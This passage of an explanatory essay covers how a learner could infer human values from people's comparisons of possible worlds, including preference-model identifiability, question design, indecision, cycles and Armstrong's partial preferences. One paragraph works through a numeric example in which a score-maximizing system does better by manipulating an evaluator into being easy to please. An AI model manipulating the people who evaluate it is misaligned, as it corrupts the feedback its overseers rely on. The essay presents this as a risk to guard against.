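The second row has a direct counterpart in the Bradley–Terry formula. If V(A) is 20 and V(B) is 10, the evaluator chooses A 88% of the time. If the values are instead −20 and −10, and the 0.2 in the formula becomes −0.2, the evaluator tends to choose the worse option. The chance of choosing A is still 88%, because the two minus signs cancel. The same is true for every pair of worlds, so more comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. The usual method avoids the problem by assuming that people tend to choose what they value more.

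That assumption is sensible, but it didn't come from the data. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't justify it either under Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and reward together. Reversing both adds only a little to the program, so the backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The "wants nothing" and "wants to do exactly what they do" explanations are close to the simplest possible, because a learner can build either from the policy with a few extra lines of code.

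These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short, a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, because it must specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if this conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

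They conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody can deduce these from observation. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. How few would be enough is an open question.

One possible source is how a person reaches a decision. In a poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Her call fits both explanations, but if we could see that she judged her chances from the cards, money would be the better one. To see that, we would need to know what the parts of her reasoning refer to, which is Wentworth's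 pointers problem again, inside a human brain.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest another assumption, *resource rationality*, that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. Many apparent biases can then be treated as shortcuts, and choices made after more thought count for more. This suits comparisons of worlds, where the evaluator has too much to take in. It is still a normative assumption, so it offers a way to proceed despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result but doesn't refute it.

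### Someone who picks A over B

Suppose an evaluator in the three-world example picks A over B. They may not care that A gives people much less control, or they may care but not have noticed. Under both explanations, the chance of choosing A is 65%, and as long as the descriptions leave control out, both predict the same answers about every other pair.

The obvious next step is to tell the evaluator about control and ask again.

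| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| They don't care about control | A | A |
| They care, but missed it | A | B |
| They don't care, but the reminder pressured them | A | B |

If they understood what they were told and still choose A, this is evidence that they don't care enough about control to change their answer. If they switch to B, they may have corrected a mistake, or they may have said what they guessed the designer wanted to hear. To treat the second answer as the better one, the learner has to assume that true and relevant information usually improves people's judgement. That assumption is normative, and it holds only if the information was presented fairly.

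### Correction or manipulation

Armstrong and Mindermann contrast informative adverts, which help people get what they want, with manipulative ones, which make people buy things that serve their wants badly. They say that a system *overrides* someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores much worse by that function than it could have.

Applying this definition requires already knowing what the person wants, which the comparisons are meant to reveal. The definition also has no neutral starting point, because leaving someone uninformed can count as overriding their values if they then choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the definition doesn't capture self-determination. A system that made people perfectly rational against their will could satisfy it.

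A system that maximizes its expected score may also have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to one account of what someone values, and can earn 10 points by those values if it leaves the person alone. If it instead makes the person easy to please, it earns only 9.9 points by those values, but 100 points in the 1% case where the changed person's wishes are the ones that count. Its expected score is then 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.8, so it does better by changing them. A system that benefits from an evaluator's answer therefore shouldn't decide what the evaluator hears before answering.

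Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning new facts from changing values, as when someone practises an art form until they come to love it. That person has new wants rather than better information about their old ones. A learner should record the change without using it to correct the person's earlier answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody has a settled way to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones, so the following tests are proposals for the narrower case of new information.

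1. Check that the information is true and covers both worlds. A list of true facts about A's faults, with nothing about B's, is still misleading.
2. Give other evaluators an equally long and vivid statement about something irrelevant. If 40 out of 100 switch after reading about control, and 35 out of 100 switch after reading about the colour of the council building, most of the effect is not due to control.
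3. Change the wording, the order and the person who presents the information. A correction should survive all three.
4. Let someone who prefers A reply, then wait a week and ask again.
5. Tell the evaluator who chose the information and why, and ask whether they still want the new answer to count.

Suppose an evaluator switches from world A to world B after reading that A's council appoints its own successors. They stick with B after hearing that its elected councils are slow and often corrupt, and still choose it a week later, knowing why the designer told them about A's council. The learner then has good reason to treat the switch as a correction. If they instead go back to A when a different person reads them the same facts, the learner should treat the comparison as unsettled, since the first answer may have been uninformed and the second may have been a reaction to the person presenting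 the facts.

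## Asking people to compare worlds

A thousand worlds make 499,500 pairs. At a minute each, judging every pair would take one person about four years of full-time work. Sorting takes far fewer comparisons, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C usually doesn't need to compare A with C. About 10,000 comparisons would be enough to sort the thousand worlds, and a knockout tournament would find the best one in 999.

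These smaller numbers assume that the evaluator never makes a mistake, and a thousand worlds is a tiny sample, since thirty yes-or-no features make about 1.07 billion different descriptions. Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of comparisons per person plausible, while hundreds quickly become a burden. A designer therefore has to choose the questions carefully, and also decide which answers to allow and how to present the two worlds.

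### Choosing what to ask

With so few questions, the learner has to assume that features affect value in some regular way. The simplest assumption is that value is a weighted sum of the features, so each answer gives some information about the weights.

Suppose the learner knows only that a point of health is worth between 0 and 4 points of comfort. It can ask someone to choose between two worlds that are alike except that one has 4 more points of comfort and the other has 2 more points of health. Someone who picks the healthier world must value a point of health at more than 2 points of comfort, so the answer halves the range. Each further question can halve it again, and after ten answers the range is less than 0.004 wide. If one world had been both healthier and more comfortable, the answer would not have narrowed the range.

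Methods for many features work in a similar way. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) presents a method that tracks every value function that still fits the answers and looks for questions that shrink this set quickly. The method assumes that people answer without error, since one wrong answer could permanently rule out the true value function. The paper also describes two earlier methods that tolerate some wrong answers. Bertsimas and O'Hair's (2013) allows a limited number of inconsistent answers, and Sauré and Vielma's (2019) keeps a probability distribution over the possible value functions and updates it after each answer.

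Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, show how much the choice of questions matters when value is a weighted sum of known features. They distinguish predicting a person's answers to new questions from recovering the person's weights. If the questions arrive at random and the person makes no mistakes, the learner can predict well after a number of answers roughly proportional to the number of features, but it may never recover the weights. In one counterexample, one option beats the other on every feature in every question, so the learner can predict every answer without learning anything about trade-offs. This matters for worlds because the guarantee of good prediction covers only new pairs that resemble the old ones, and a system searching for the best possible world may end up at one unlike any that people judged.

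According to Ge and colleagues, a learner that makes up its own questions can recover the weights with a number of questions that grows in proportion to m log(m/ε), where m is the number of features and ε is the error allowed. With thirty features, measuring 29 weights relative to the thirtieth and halving the range of each ten times would take 290 questions. That is too many for most people but very few compared with a billion descriptions.

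Ge and colleagues deal with mistakes by repeating questions, which can greatly increase the number of answers needed. If an evaluator picks the better world 88% of the time, the majority of three answers is right about 96% of the time. If they pick it only 55% of the time, as an informed evaluator would when comparing B with C in the three-world example, it takes about 270 answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent, so they don't apply to someone who remembers their last answer or overlooks the same feature every time.

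Made-up questions also have to make sense to people, but the ideal question for learning how much weight they give to health might involve a society with perfect health and no doctors. Ge and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

### Informative questions that people can answer

The questions that seem most useful for training a learner are often the hardest for people to answer. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that when several reward functions disagreed most about which robot behaviour was better, the two behaviours often looked identical to people. The researchers let people skip such questions and included more randomly chosen ones. In *DAPPER* (2025), another robotics study, people said they couldn't tell the options apart in around 60% of the most similar pairs, but this stopped once the options differed enough.

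One remedy is to choose questions by *mutual information*, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the person's values from an answer. Suppose two value functions are equally likely. For one pair of worlds, the first function predicts that the person will choose X 88% of the time, and the second predicts 12%. For another pair, they predict 55% and 45%. In both cases, the learner gives each world a 50% chance of being chosen, but an answer about the first pair would provide 0.47 bits of information about the person's values, and an answer about the second only 0.007. The second pair is a near-tie under both value functions, so the answer would be mostly noise. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) recommends this approach partly because it leads to easier questions. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so learners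 usually pick the best next question.

If the system only needs to find the best world, it can ask even fewer questions by ignoring the order of the bad ones. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, propose a method for this called ALEC. It starts with enough comparisons to connect all the options, then ranks them and asks the person to compare the current leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. After each answer it ranks everything again, so the leader can change. It stops when it estimates a low enough chance that the leader is more than, say, 5% worse than the best option.

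Comparing every pair of 15 options would take 105 questions. ALEC would start with 15 questions and, under the limit used in the main simulations, ask at most 30 more. Stopping early cut the additional questions by 11–36%. Of the runs that stopped early, at most 9.5% had a loss above the 5% tolerance, close to the 10% target.

These simulations had no human participants. ALEC also needs a list of options to start from, so it could help choose among the last fifteen worlds but could not narrow down the first billion. It relies on the answers it gets, so if every description left out people's control over their institutions, it could select World A with high confidence.

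### Why small questions can miss large values

A designer might try to make the task easier by asking about one part of a world at a time, such as which of two towns should get a new hospital. But Flanigan and Si found that case-by-case answers can hide a person's most holistic priorities. In their model, each *priority* ranks complete decision rules and has a weight.

Their simplest example has two recipients, here called Ann and Ben, and two equally useful goods. An egalitarian wants each of them to get one. Asked who should get the first good, the egalitarian would choose Ann if the second is going to Ben, and Ben if the second is going to Ann. Without information about the second good, the egalitarian has no reason to prefer either recipient. The same is true when the question is about the second good, so nobody could tell from the answers that this person is an egalitarian.

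Suppose this person gives equality 90% of the weight and helping family 10%, and Ann is their sister. In both questions, helping family is their only reason to prefer anyone, so they choose Ann. The learner infers that they care only about family and gives Ann both goods. By the person's own weights, this outcome is worth 0.1, while one good each would be worth 0.95.

People's comparisons can also be misleading about their priorities. Suppose someone thinks Ann should get 60% of the goods and Ben 40%, and measures unfairness by adding up the squared differences between their actual shares and these targets.

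| Who gets the goods | Unfairness |
|---|---|
| One each | 0.02 |
| Both to Ann | 0.32 |
| Both to Ben | 0.72 |

Giving the first good to Ann reduces unfairness by 0.70 if the second goes to Ben, while giving it to Ben reduces unfairness by only 0.30 if the second goes to Ann. Someone who averages over these two possibilities will therefore choose Ann for the first good and, by the same reasoning, for the second. A learner that treats each choice separately will infer that Ann should get both goods, although the person choosing would much prefer that Ann and Ben get one each.

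Both examples assume that people give equal consideration to everything that might happen elsewhere. Real people may picture something more specific, such as today's distribution. The learner could then infer more from their answers, but only if it knew what they pictured. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first and then using the answers to estimate the weights.

Comparing whole worlds avoids the problem if the description includes the whole pattern. "The north has good hospitals" isn't enough for someone who cares about equality. The description should also cover the south's hospitals, even if this makes the question longer.

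### Which answers to allow

The simplest format is a forced choice, in which the evaluator must pick one world. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that a person who has to choose between incomparable options may choose at random, and so reverse their choice the next time. The reversal looks like irrationality to the learner.

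Another format also asks people how strong their preference is. ALEC, for example, uses judgements of how many times better one option is than another. These judgements carry more information than a plain choice, but "three times better" is hard to interpret for worlds because it needs a zero point, which comparisons don't provide. People may also mean different things by "slightly" and "much", just as they use rating scales differently.

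*Comparing Comparisons* proposes the *distinguishability query*, a way to learn about strength of preference without a rating scale. The evaluator sees two pairs, says which pair is easier to compare, and then chooses the better option in that pair. If A against B is easier than C against D, the learner infers that the difference in value between A and B is larger. The method did well on standard tests of learning from feedback. With worlds, however, the evaluator must read four descriptions instead of two, and a pair might be easier to compare only because its descriptions are short.

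The remaining format lets people say that two worlds are equal or that they can't choose between them. Flanigan and Si's model treats these as different states. It adds up the evidence for each option separately instead of keeping only the difference between the totals. In the invented figures below, the person is *indifferent* if the total evidence is under 0.25, and *conflicted* if the difference is less than a quarter of the total.

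| Evidence for X | Evidence for Y | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Indifferent |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflicted |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Prefers X |

A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it would treat the first two rows almost identically. But the first could be a choice between two shades of paint for the council building, and the second could be a choice between prosperity and free elections.

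Some evidence suggests that conflict is common. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen people showed signs of indecision, 8 of them in at least two of the choices. The signs included hedging and self-correction, so some of these people may still have had a clear preference.

Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with different weights on five features to see what happens when undecided people must choose. The learner assumed that everyone followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people chose by another method whenever they were indifferent or conflicted. The estimated weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. The table gives the resulting losses in value, as a share of the range between the best and worst choices.

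| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Used their most important priority that favoured either side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small enough that a designer might accept them for a system that makes thousands of minor decisions. A system that chooses one world makes a single enormous decision, so the last column is more relevant.

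Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report indecision. With moderate amounts of indecision, the error in the weights (at most 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, versus 0.16 with forced choices, even though the people making those choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Discarding the undecided answers raised the error to 0.34, partly because those answers are not a random sample.

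The health and comfort example shows why indecision is so informative. If someone prefers the healthier world, the learner can infer only that a point of health is worth more than 2 points of comfort to them, whereas if they can't decide, that suggests it is worth about 2.

A single "can't decide" answer worked almost as well as separate answers for indifference and conflict. Forced choices did better only when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything. The main weakness of this result is that the simulated people reported their indecision honestly. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the extra answer to avoid thinking. The saving may also be smaller if the learner doesn't choose its own questions. The case for offering the option is still strong, and a designer can include a few easy pairs to check whether anyone is overusing it.

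### Side by side or one at a time

A designer could show each evaluator two worlds together, or show them only one and ask how good it is. Experiments by the psychologist Christopher Hsee show that this choice can reverse how people rank two options, even when the question is the same.

In an experiment from *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), students said how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on rationality, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one and $20 for the larger. Those who saw both offered an average of $19 and $27.

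Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge in isolation. Most people don't know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries makes the difference in entries obvious.

He found the same pattern when students set salaries for two programmers. Students who saw both programmers offered $33,200 to the one with more experience and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Other students saw only one programmer, and they offered $26,800 to the more experienced one or $32,700 to the one with better grades (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*).

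The best test of the explanation used two CD players. Player J had less sound distortion, and player S held more CDs. Some students also learned the range of distortion found in most players, from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| What students saw | Price for J | Price for S |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with range | $222 | $186 |
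| One player, with range | $222 | $177 |

Telling people the range made the reversal disappear. In another study, students rated an applicant's potential from a score on an unfamiliar test. When students had no information about the test, raising the score from 1,100 to 1,400 increased the average rating only from 5.1 to 5.8 out of 10. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the average rating increased from 3.0 to 8.3.

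Explaining only some of the features can also cause a reversal. Hsee asked students to evaluate two televisions described by numbers for picture clarity and warranty. When students didn't know what either number meant, they favoured the clearer television whether they saw one or both. When they knew that the warranty number meant months, students who saw only one television favoured the one with the longer warranty, although the difference was small enough to be chance. A description that explains what a health score means but not a freedom score may likewise give health more influence than evaluators would want.

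These results support showing worlds in pairs, since most people have no idea whether a given score for a whole civilisation is good. In some cases the side-by-side answer is also clearly better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven other intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which makes sense because they could throw the broken pieces away.

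It isn't always clear whether people judge better when they compare options or when they rate them one at a time. In a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, people considered settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour with $500 each, 75% found the unequal split more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Someone who prefers the equal split might care about fairness but lose sight of it when they see the extra $100. Like people rating one settlement at a time, the inhabitants of a world see only their own, so they would notice unfair treatment every day but might never know that another possible world had slightly larger kitchens.

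A reasonable design is to have people compare two worlds in most questions, give the range and today's value for every feature, and sometimes have people judge a single world as a check. If the two methods give different answers, the designer should find out which feature causes the difference before trusting either one.

### A sample question

For worlds A and B, a question might look like this, with invented figures based on their comfort and health scores.

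> Here are two ways this country could be fifty years from now. If something isn't mentioned, assume it is the same as today.

| | Lowest of all worlds | Today | World A | World B | Highest of all worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes that are warm, dry and uncrowded | 30% | 50% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| People who reach 75 in good health | 40% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 90% |

> Considering everything you care about, and not just where you would like to live, which world is better?
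>
> - World A
> - World B
> - They are equally good
> - I can't say which is better
> - Before answering, I would need to know: ______

The extra columns help evaluators judge unfamiliar figures, as the range did for the CD players. The worlds have neutral names because a name like "the comfortable world" would draw attention to one feature. Half the evaluators should see B first. The question asks about everything evaluators care about so that they don't answer only for themselves. "Equally good" and "I can't say" are separate answers because being unable to choose isn't the same as a tie, even if the learner could work with one answer for both.

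World A is better on both rows, so this pair can't show how people trade comfort against health. It is more useful for checking whether something outside the table matters to them. Something probably does if they choose B or use the blank to ask who runs the country. If people today have more control over their institutions than they would in World A, the instruction about unmentioned things is false, and the designer should correct the description before showing it to anyone.

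## Turning comparisons into a ranking of all worlds

Even thousands of answers cover only some pairs of worlds, but the learner has to rank all worlds, including those nobody has described yet. It first uses the answers to infer scores for the worlds people compared. It then estimates the value of complete worlds from judgements about a few features. This second inference is much riskier because features can change each other's value.

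### Fitting scores to the answers

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of each answer when the scores are known. The learner has the answers but not the scores, so it searches for the scores that would have made those answers most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*.

Suppose ten people compare X with Y, and seven choose X. The probability of that exact set of answers depends on how far X leads:

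| Lead of X over Y | Chance that one person chooses X | Probability of the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0010 |
| 4.2 | 70% | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.0007 |

The best lead is 4.2 points, which makes the predicted share of choices equal to the observed share. With many worlds, the learner adjusts all the scores together to make the total of this penalty over all the answers as small as possible:

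penalty = log(1 + e^(−0.2 × (V(chosen) − V(rejected))))

The penalty for an answer is 0.13 if the chosen world leads by 10 points and 2.13 if it trails by 10. The essay *Inferring utility functions* derives the same penalty by assuming that people perceive each option's value with some random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of choosing the better option follows a curve almost identical to the logistic one. The essay also describes a small neural network trained on program-generated comparisons between items in a list. The network recovered the right order even when 10% of the choices were random.

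Scores can fit people's answers well and still be wrong. If the evaluators in the three-world example don't notice control, scores of about 3 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C fit their answers almost exactly, but they rank A, the worst world, first.

The method estimates the gap between two worlds' scores from how often people disagree with each other or with themselves. If everyone always chose X over Y, and no other answers limited the gap, a larger gap would always fit the answers better, so the estimate would grow without limit. Designers usually prevent this by penalizing extreme scores, but the gap then depends partly on the penalty. People may also disagree about a pair because the descriptions are confusing, and then the method will wrongly treat the worlds as close in value.

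Gambles are another way to measure gaps. The worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, and a person chooses between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble between those two. If they are indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of the best outcome, the middling one scores 0.6. This follows from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices between gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximising the average of such scores. *Inferring utility functions* rejects the procedure as too laborious for real people. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, people who give feedback to language models break essentially all the axioms. For example, their preferences change during labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

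Another problem is that when answers from people with different values are pooled, a designer's choice of which other worlds to include can change which of two worlds ranks higher. Suppose 60 people rank three worlds P, Q, R from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them Q, R, P. If everyone judges all three pairs, P wins 120 comparisons, Q wins 140 and R wins 40. When every pair gets the same number of answers, maximum likelihood ranks worlds by their total wins, so Q comes first even though 60% of people prefer P to Q. Without R, P would have come first. Designers should therefore check whether the top world stays first when other worlds are removed.

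### When the answers go round in a circle

People sometimes choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. One cause is that they pay attention to different features in different pairs. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, because X would have to score higher than itself.

A commenter on *Inferring utility functions* recommends *Hodge decomposition*, which splits the answers into a part that scores can express and a part that consists only of cycles. Suppose 77% of people choose X over Y, 65% choose Y over Z, and 65% choose Z over X. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these shares into leads of 6, 3 and 3 points.

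For any set of scores, the leads around a circle add up to zero, since

(V(X) − V(Y)) + (V(Y) − V(Z)) + (V(Z) − V(X)) = 0

Here the leads around the cycle add up to 12. Dividing this equally among the three comparisons gives each a cyclic part of 4. Once that is subtracted, the remaining leads can be written as differences between the worlds' scores.

| Comparison | Observed lead | Cyclic part | What is left |
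|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Y over Z | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Z over X | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The last column now adds up to zero. In it, X leads Y by 2, Z leads Y by 1, and X leads Z by 1, so the scores are 1 for X, 0 for Z and −1 for Y. These scores minimize the sum of the squared differences from the observed leads. Maximum likelihood gives the same order, with scores of about 0.8, 0 and −0.8.

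This ranking contradicts two of the three majority choices, because most people chose Z over X and Y over Z. The order X, Y, Z would contradict only one. A learner could instead look for the order that contradicts the fewest choices, but another commenter points out that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast when there are many options. That commenter compares the two approaches to coaches advising someone who prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla. If the preferences are equally strong, the Hodge coach advises treating the flavours as equally good, and the other advises reversing one preference.

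For worlds, the Hodge coach gives better advice, because reversing one preference produces a winner that depends on an arbitrary choice. The decomposition also shows how much of the evidence the scores leave out. In the example, the squares of the observed leads add up to 54, and the cyclic part accounts for 48 of that, or 89%. A learner that reported only "X is best" would hide that people's answers mostly went in a circle.

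A third commenter finds it "kind of scary" to fit a single function to highly inconsistent preferences, and suggests that an AI could instead point out the inconsistency and ask people to resolve it. Asking people is safer when the cycle includes worlds the system might finally choose. If the cycle is among bad worlds, the scores are good enough, since the system won't choose any of them.

### Partial preferences

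A list of fitted scores covers only the worlds that people compared. A new world would get the same starting score whether it was wonderful or terrible, just as a new chess player starts with a standard rating, such as 1,500, regardless of skill. To score new worlds more accurately, the learner has to use what they have in common with the worlds people compared.

People often have views about the common parts. Someone who has never thought about a complete world may still be sure that it's better for people to be healthy than ill. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal values, has tried to build a full ranking from such judgements, which he calls *partial preferences*.

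His first definition, in *Partial preferences and models* (2019), divides the variables that describe a world into a foreground y, which the person is thinking about, and a background z, which includes everything else. A partial preference picks out two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and says that

(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every background z

For example, someone deciding whether to run or walk home isn't thinking about Sweden's GDP or the distance to the Voyager 2 space probe. But Armstrong adds that these are irrelevant only within a reasonable range. If Voyager 2 were about to land on the person's head, it would affect how fast they ran. The formula covers every background, even though the person meant only those they would normally expect. A system that searches for the best possible world will probably consider many backgrounds that nobody expected.

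The definition also compares only two foreground values, so it can't express "the more people smile, the better", which ranks three smiling people above two and two above one. Later in 2019, Armstrong replaced it with a *preorder*, a ranking that can contain ties and leave some pairs unranked. The preorder for this preference ranks worlds by the number of people smiling, but only when the worlds are otherwise the same.

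He then turns the preorder into a utility function. In the simplest case, the worlds form separate chains, each with a clear order from worst to best. Neighbours in a chain are 2 points apart, each chain is centred on zero, and worlds that the preference doesn't mention get 0. If A, B, C and D form one chain from worst to best, and X, Y and Z form another, the scores are:

| Chain | Scores |
|---|---|
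| A, B, C, D | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| X, Y, Z | −2, 0, 2 |

For more complicated preorders, Armstrong first merges any worlds that form a cycle, which makes them tie. He then fixes the overall scale and minimises the sum of the squared gaps between neighbouring worlds, which makes the gaps as even as possible.

Readers objected to the simple case. One asked why there should be separate chains, since a person might rank two worlds below the same third one without comparing those two. Armstrong answered that preorders don't have to form chains but that sensible partial preferences should. The reader replied that this holds only if each preference is about a single feature, and gave an example of the problem. Suppose someone says that more social connection is better when everyone has food and shelter, and that a good safety net is better when everyone lives in extreme poverty. These preferences create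 one chain of good worlds and one of terrible worlds. Because the method centres both chains on zero, the good worlds and the terrible ones have the same average score.

Armstrong solved this by adding a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met, but someone has to think of adding it. The method treats missing information as evidence that two groups of worlds are equally good on average, but the person may have thought the difference too obvious to mention.

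Another reader showed that the scores depend on how finely someone divides up the worlds. In the table, D scores 3 and Z scores 2. If the second chain also includes two near-copies of X, each with one atom moved, and the person very slightly prefers X to the first and the first to the second, the chain has five members with scores of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Z then scores 4 and ranks above D. Armstrong replied that such weak preferences belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight. That fixes the example but makes the ranking depend on the weights, which can't be derived from the comparisons in a preorder.

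He changed the definition again in *Toy model piece #4* (2019). A partial preference is now a rule that matches each world with a slightly worse one, such as the same world with one fewer person. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a chain of worlds, and the method rescales each chain so that its ends are the same distance apart, however many steps it has. The rule must match worlds one to one, so "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches" has to become two preferences.

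An example in the same post shows why "everything else the same" can be impossible. Someone may think worlds with more people are better, whether the background is an idyllic village or a civilisation spread across many stars. But a population of 10²⁰ makes sense only in the second. A learner therefore can't assume that population can change freely while the rest of the world stays the same.

### Combining partial preferences

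Armstrong originally planned to add up the utility functions from different partial preferences. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* explains why he gave this up. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. If they also say they prefer A to C, adding the utility functions widens the utility gap between A and C, although the first two answers already implied this preference.

In his new method, each preference sets a target for the gap between two worlds' scores, and the learner looks for the scores that come closest to meeting all the targets. Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C, each with a weight of 1. The first two preferences imply that A leads C by 2, but the third sets a target of 1. The best compromise puts A ahead of C by 4/3, with B halfway between them.

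For these equally weighted preferences, the calculation is the same as the one that splits off a cycle. The two routes from A to C differ by 1 point, and the method spreads this difference equally over the three comparisons. If the person had preferred C to A instead, all three worlds would have tied.

When no preference connects two groups of worlds, the new method still gives both groups the same average score, which is the same problem as in the poverty and social connection example. Armstrong found this problem in an example where an imaginary robot sorts objects from a conveyor belt. The robot had no preference between an object of one type being on the belt and being on the floor. Some positions on the belt therefore got positive scores, although the robot only disliked having the object on the belt. A learner could instead report that it cannot compare the two groups, and ask a question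 whose answer would connect them.

### Armstrong's plan for a whole person

These definitions are part of a research agenda that Armstrong published in 2019. Its aim is to combine a person's preferences at a given time into one utility function. He wants a utility function because it is less likely than other kinds of goal to change when an AI modifies itself.

The process starts with comparisons people make in their own mental models, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Armstrong says that treating these as preferences is a normative assumption, but it avoids his impossibility theorem because mental models are part of how a person thinks, not just how they behave. To find the preferences, a system would ask short hypothetical questions that change the person's state of mind as little as possible.

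Some questions bring up several preferences at once. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of the Notre-Dame fire, where ten firefighters could go in to save a relic, with a 10% chance that they all die. Someone deciding whether they should go in might combine views about the relic, the firefighters and acceptable risk. Comparisons of whole worlds involve even more preferences, so Armstrong's approach would break them into smaller questions.

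The system would then group similar preferences, use machine learning to extend them to all possible worlds, and combine them according to their weights. Preferences about extreme situations would count for less, since people's concepts may not apply there. *Meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's own preferences, would change the weights of other preferences. For example, someone's wish to be more generous would increase the weight of their generous preferences.

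The weakest step is extending a preference to all worlds. One reader said that they value positive conscious experiences but have no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, and doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, but said the problem belonged to an earlier step, connecting the symbols in a person's head to things in the world, which is very close to the pointers problem. He guessed that this route had an over 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and that there was a 95% chance some of the ideas would help other approaches. He tested the method only on invented examples like the robot.

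### Preferences with other things equal

A footnote in *Toy model piece #4* notes that the new definition resembles *CP-nets*, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed for judgements of the form "I prefer this to that, other things being equal". A CP-net is a diagram with one point for each feature. An arrow from one feature to another means that the preference about the second depends on the first, and a table beside each feature lists the preferences.

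Suppose someone prefers elected rulers to unelected ones, other things being equal. They like grand public buildings if the rulers are elected, but prefer plain ones if the rulers are not, because the grandeur would then be for the rulers' benefit. These judgements rank all four combinations:

1. Elected rulers, grand buildings
2. Elected rulers, plain buildings
3. Unelected rulers, plain buildings
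4. Unelected rulers, grand buildings

Each step down the list changes one feature for the worse and leaves the other unchanged. In general, a CP-net ranks one world above another if a series of such steps leads from the first to the second.

This method uses partial judgements carefully, because it never makes up a trade-off. But it leaves most pairs of worlds unranked, as keeping separate scores for freedom and security does. With thirty yes-or-no features that people value independently, it would rank only about 1 in 2,800 randomly chosen pairs. Ranking the rest requires knowing how much each feature is worth.

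### When values add up

The simplest way to include amounts is to give each feature a value and add them up. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) explains when this is valid. If the options have at least three features and the choice involves no risk, the main condition is that the trade-off between any two features doesn't depend on the others. For example, if one point of health makes up for one point of comfort when people have a lot of control, it must also do so when they have very little. Given some technical conditions, an option's value is then a sum with one term for each feature. A term doesn't have to grow at a constant rate, so the tenth point of comfort can count for less than the first.

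For gambles, the condition is stricter and is called *additive independence*. A person's preferences must depend only on the chances for each feature separately, and not on which levels occur together. A designer can test this with two gambles, each decided by a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Comfort 8, control 8 | Comfort 2, control 2 |
| Gamble 2 | Comfort 8, control 2 | Comfort 2, control 8 |

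Both gambles give a 50% chance of each comfort level and a 50% chance of each control level, so under additive independence they are equally good. With the formula comfort + 2 × control, both are worth 15 on average.

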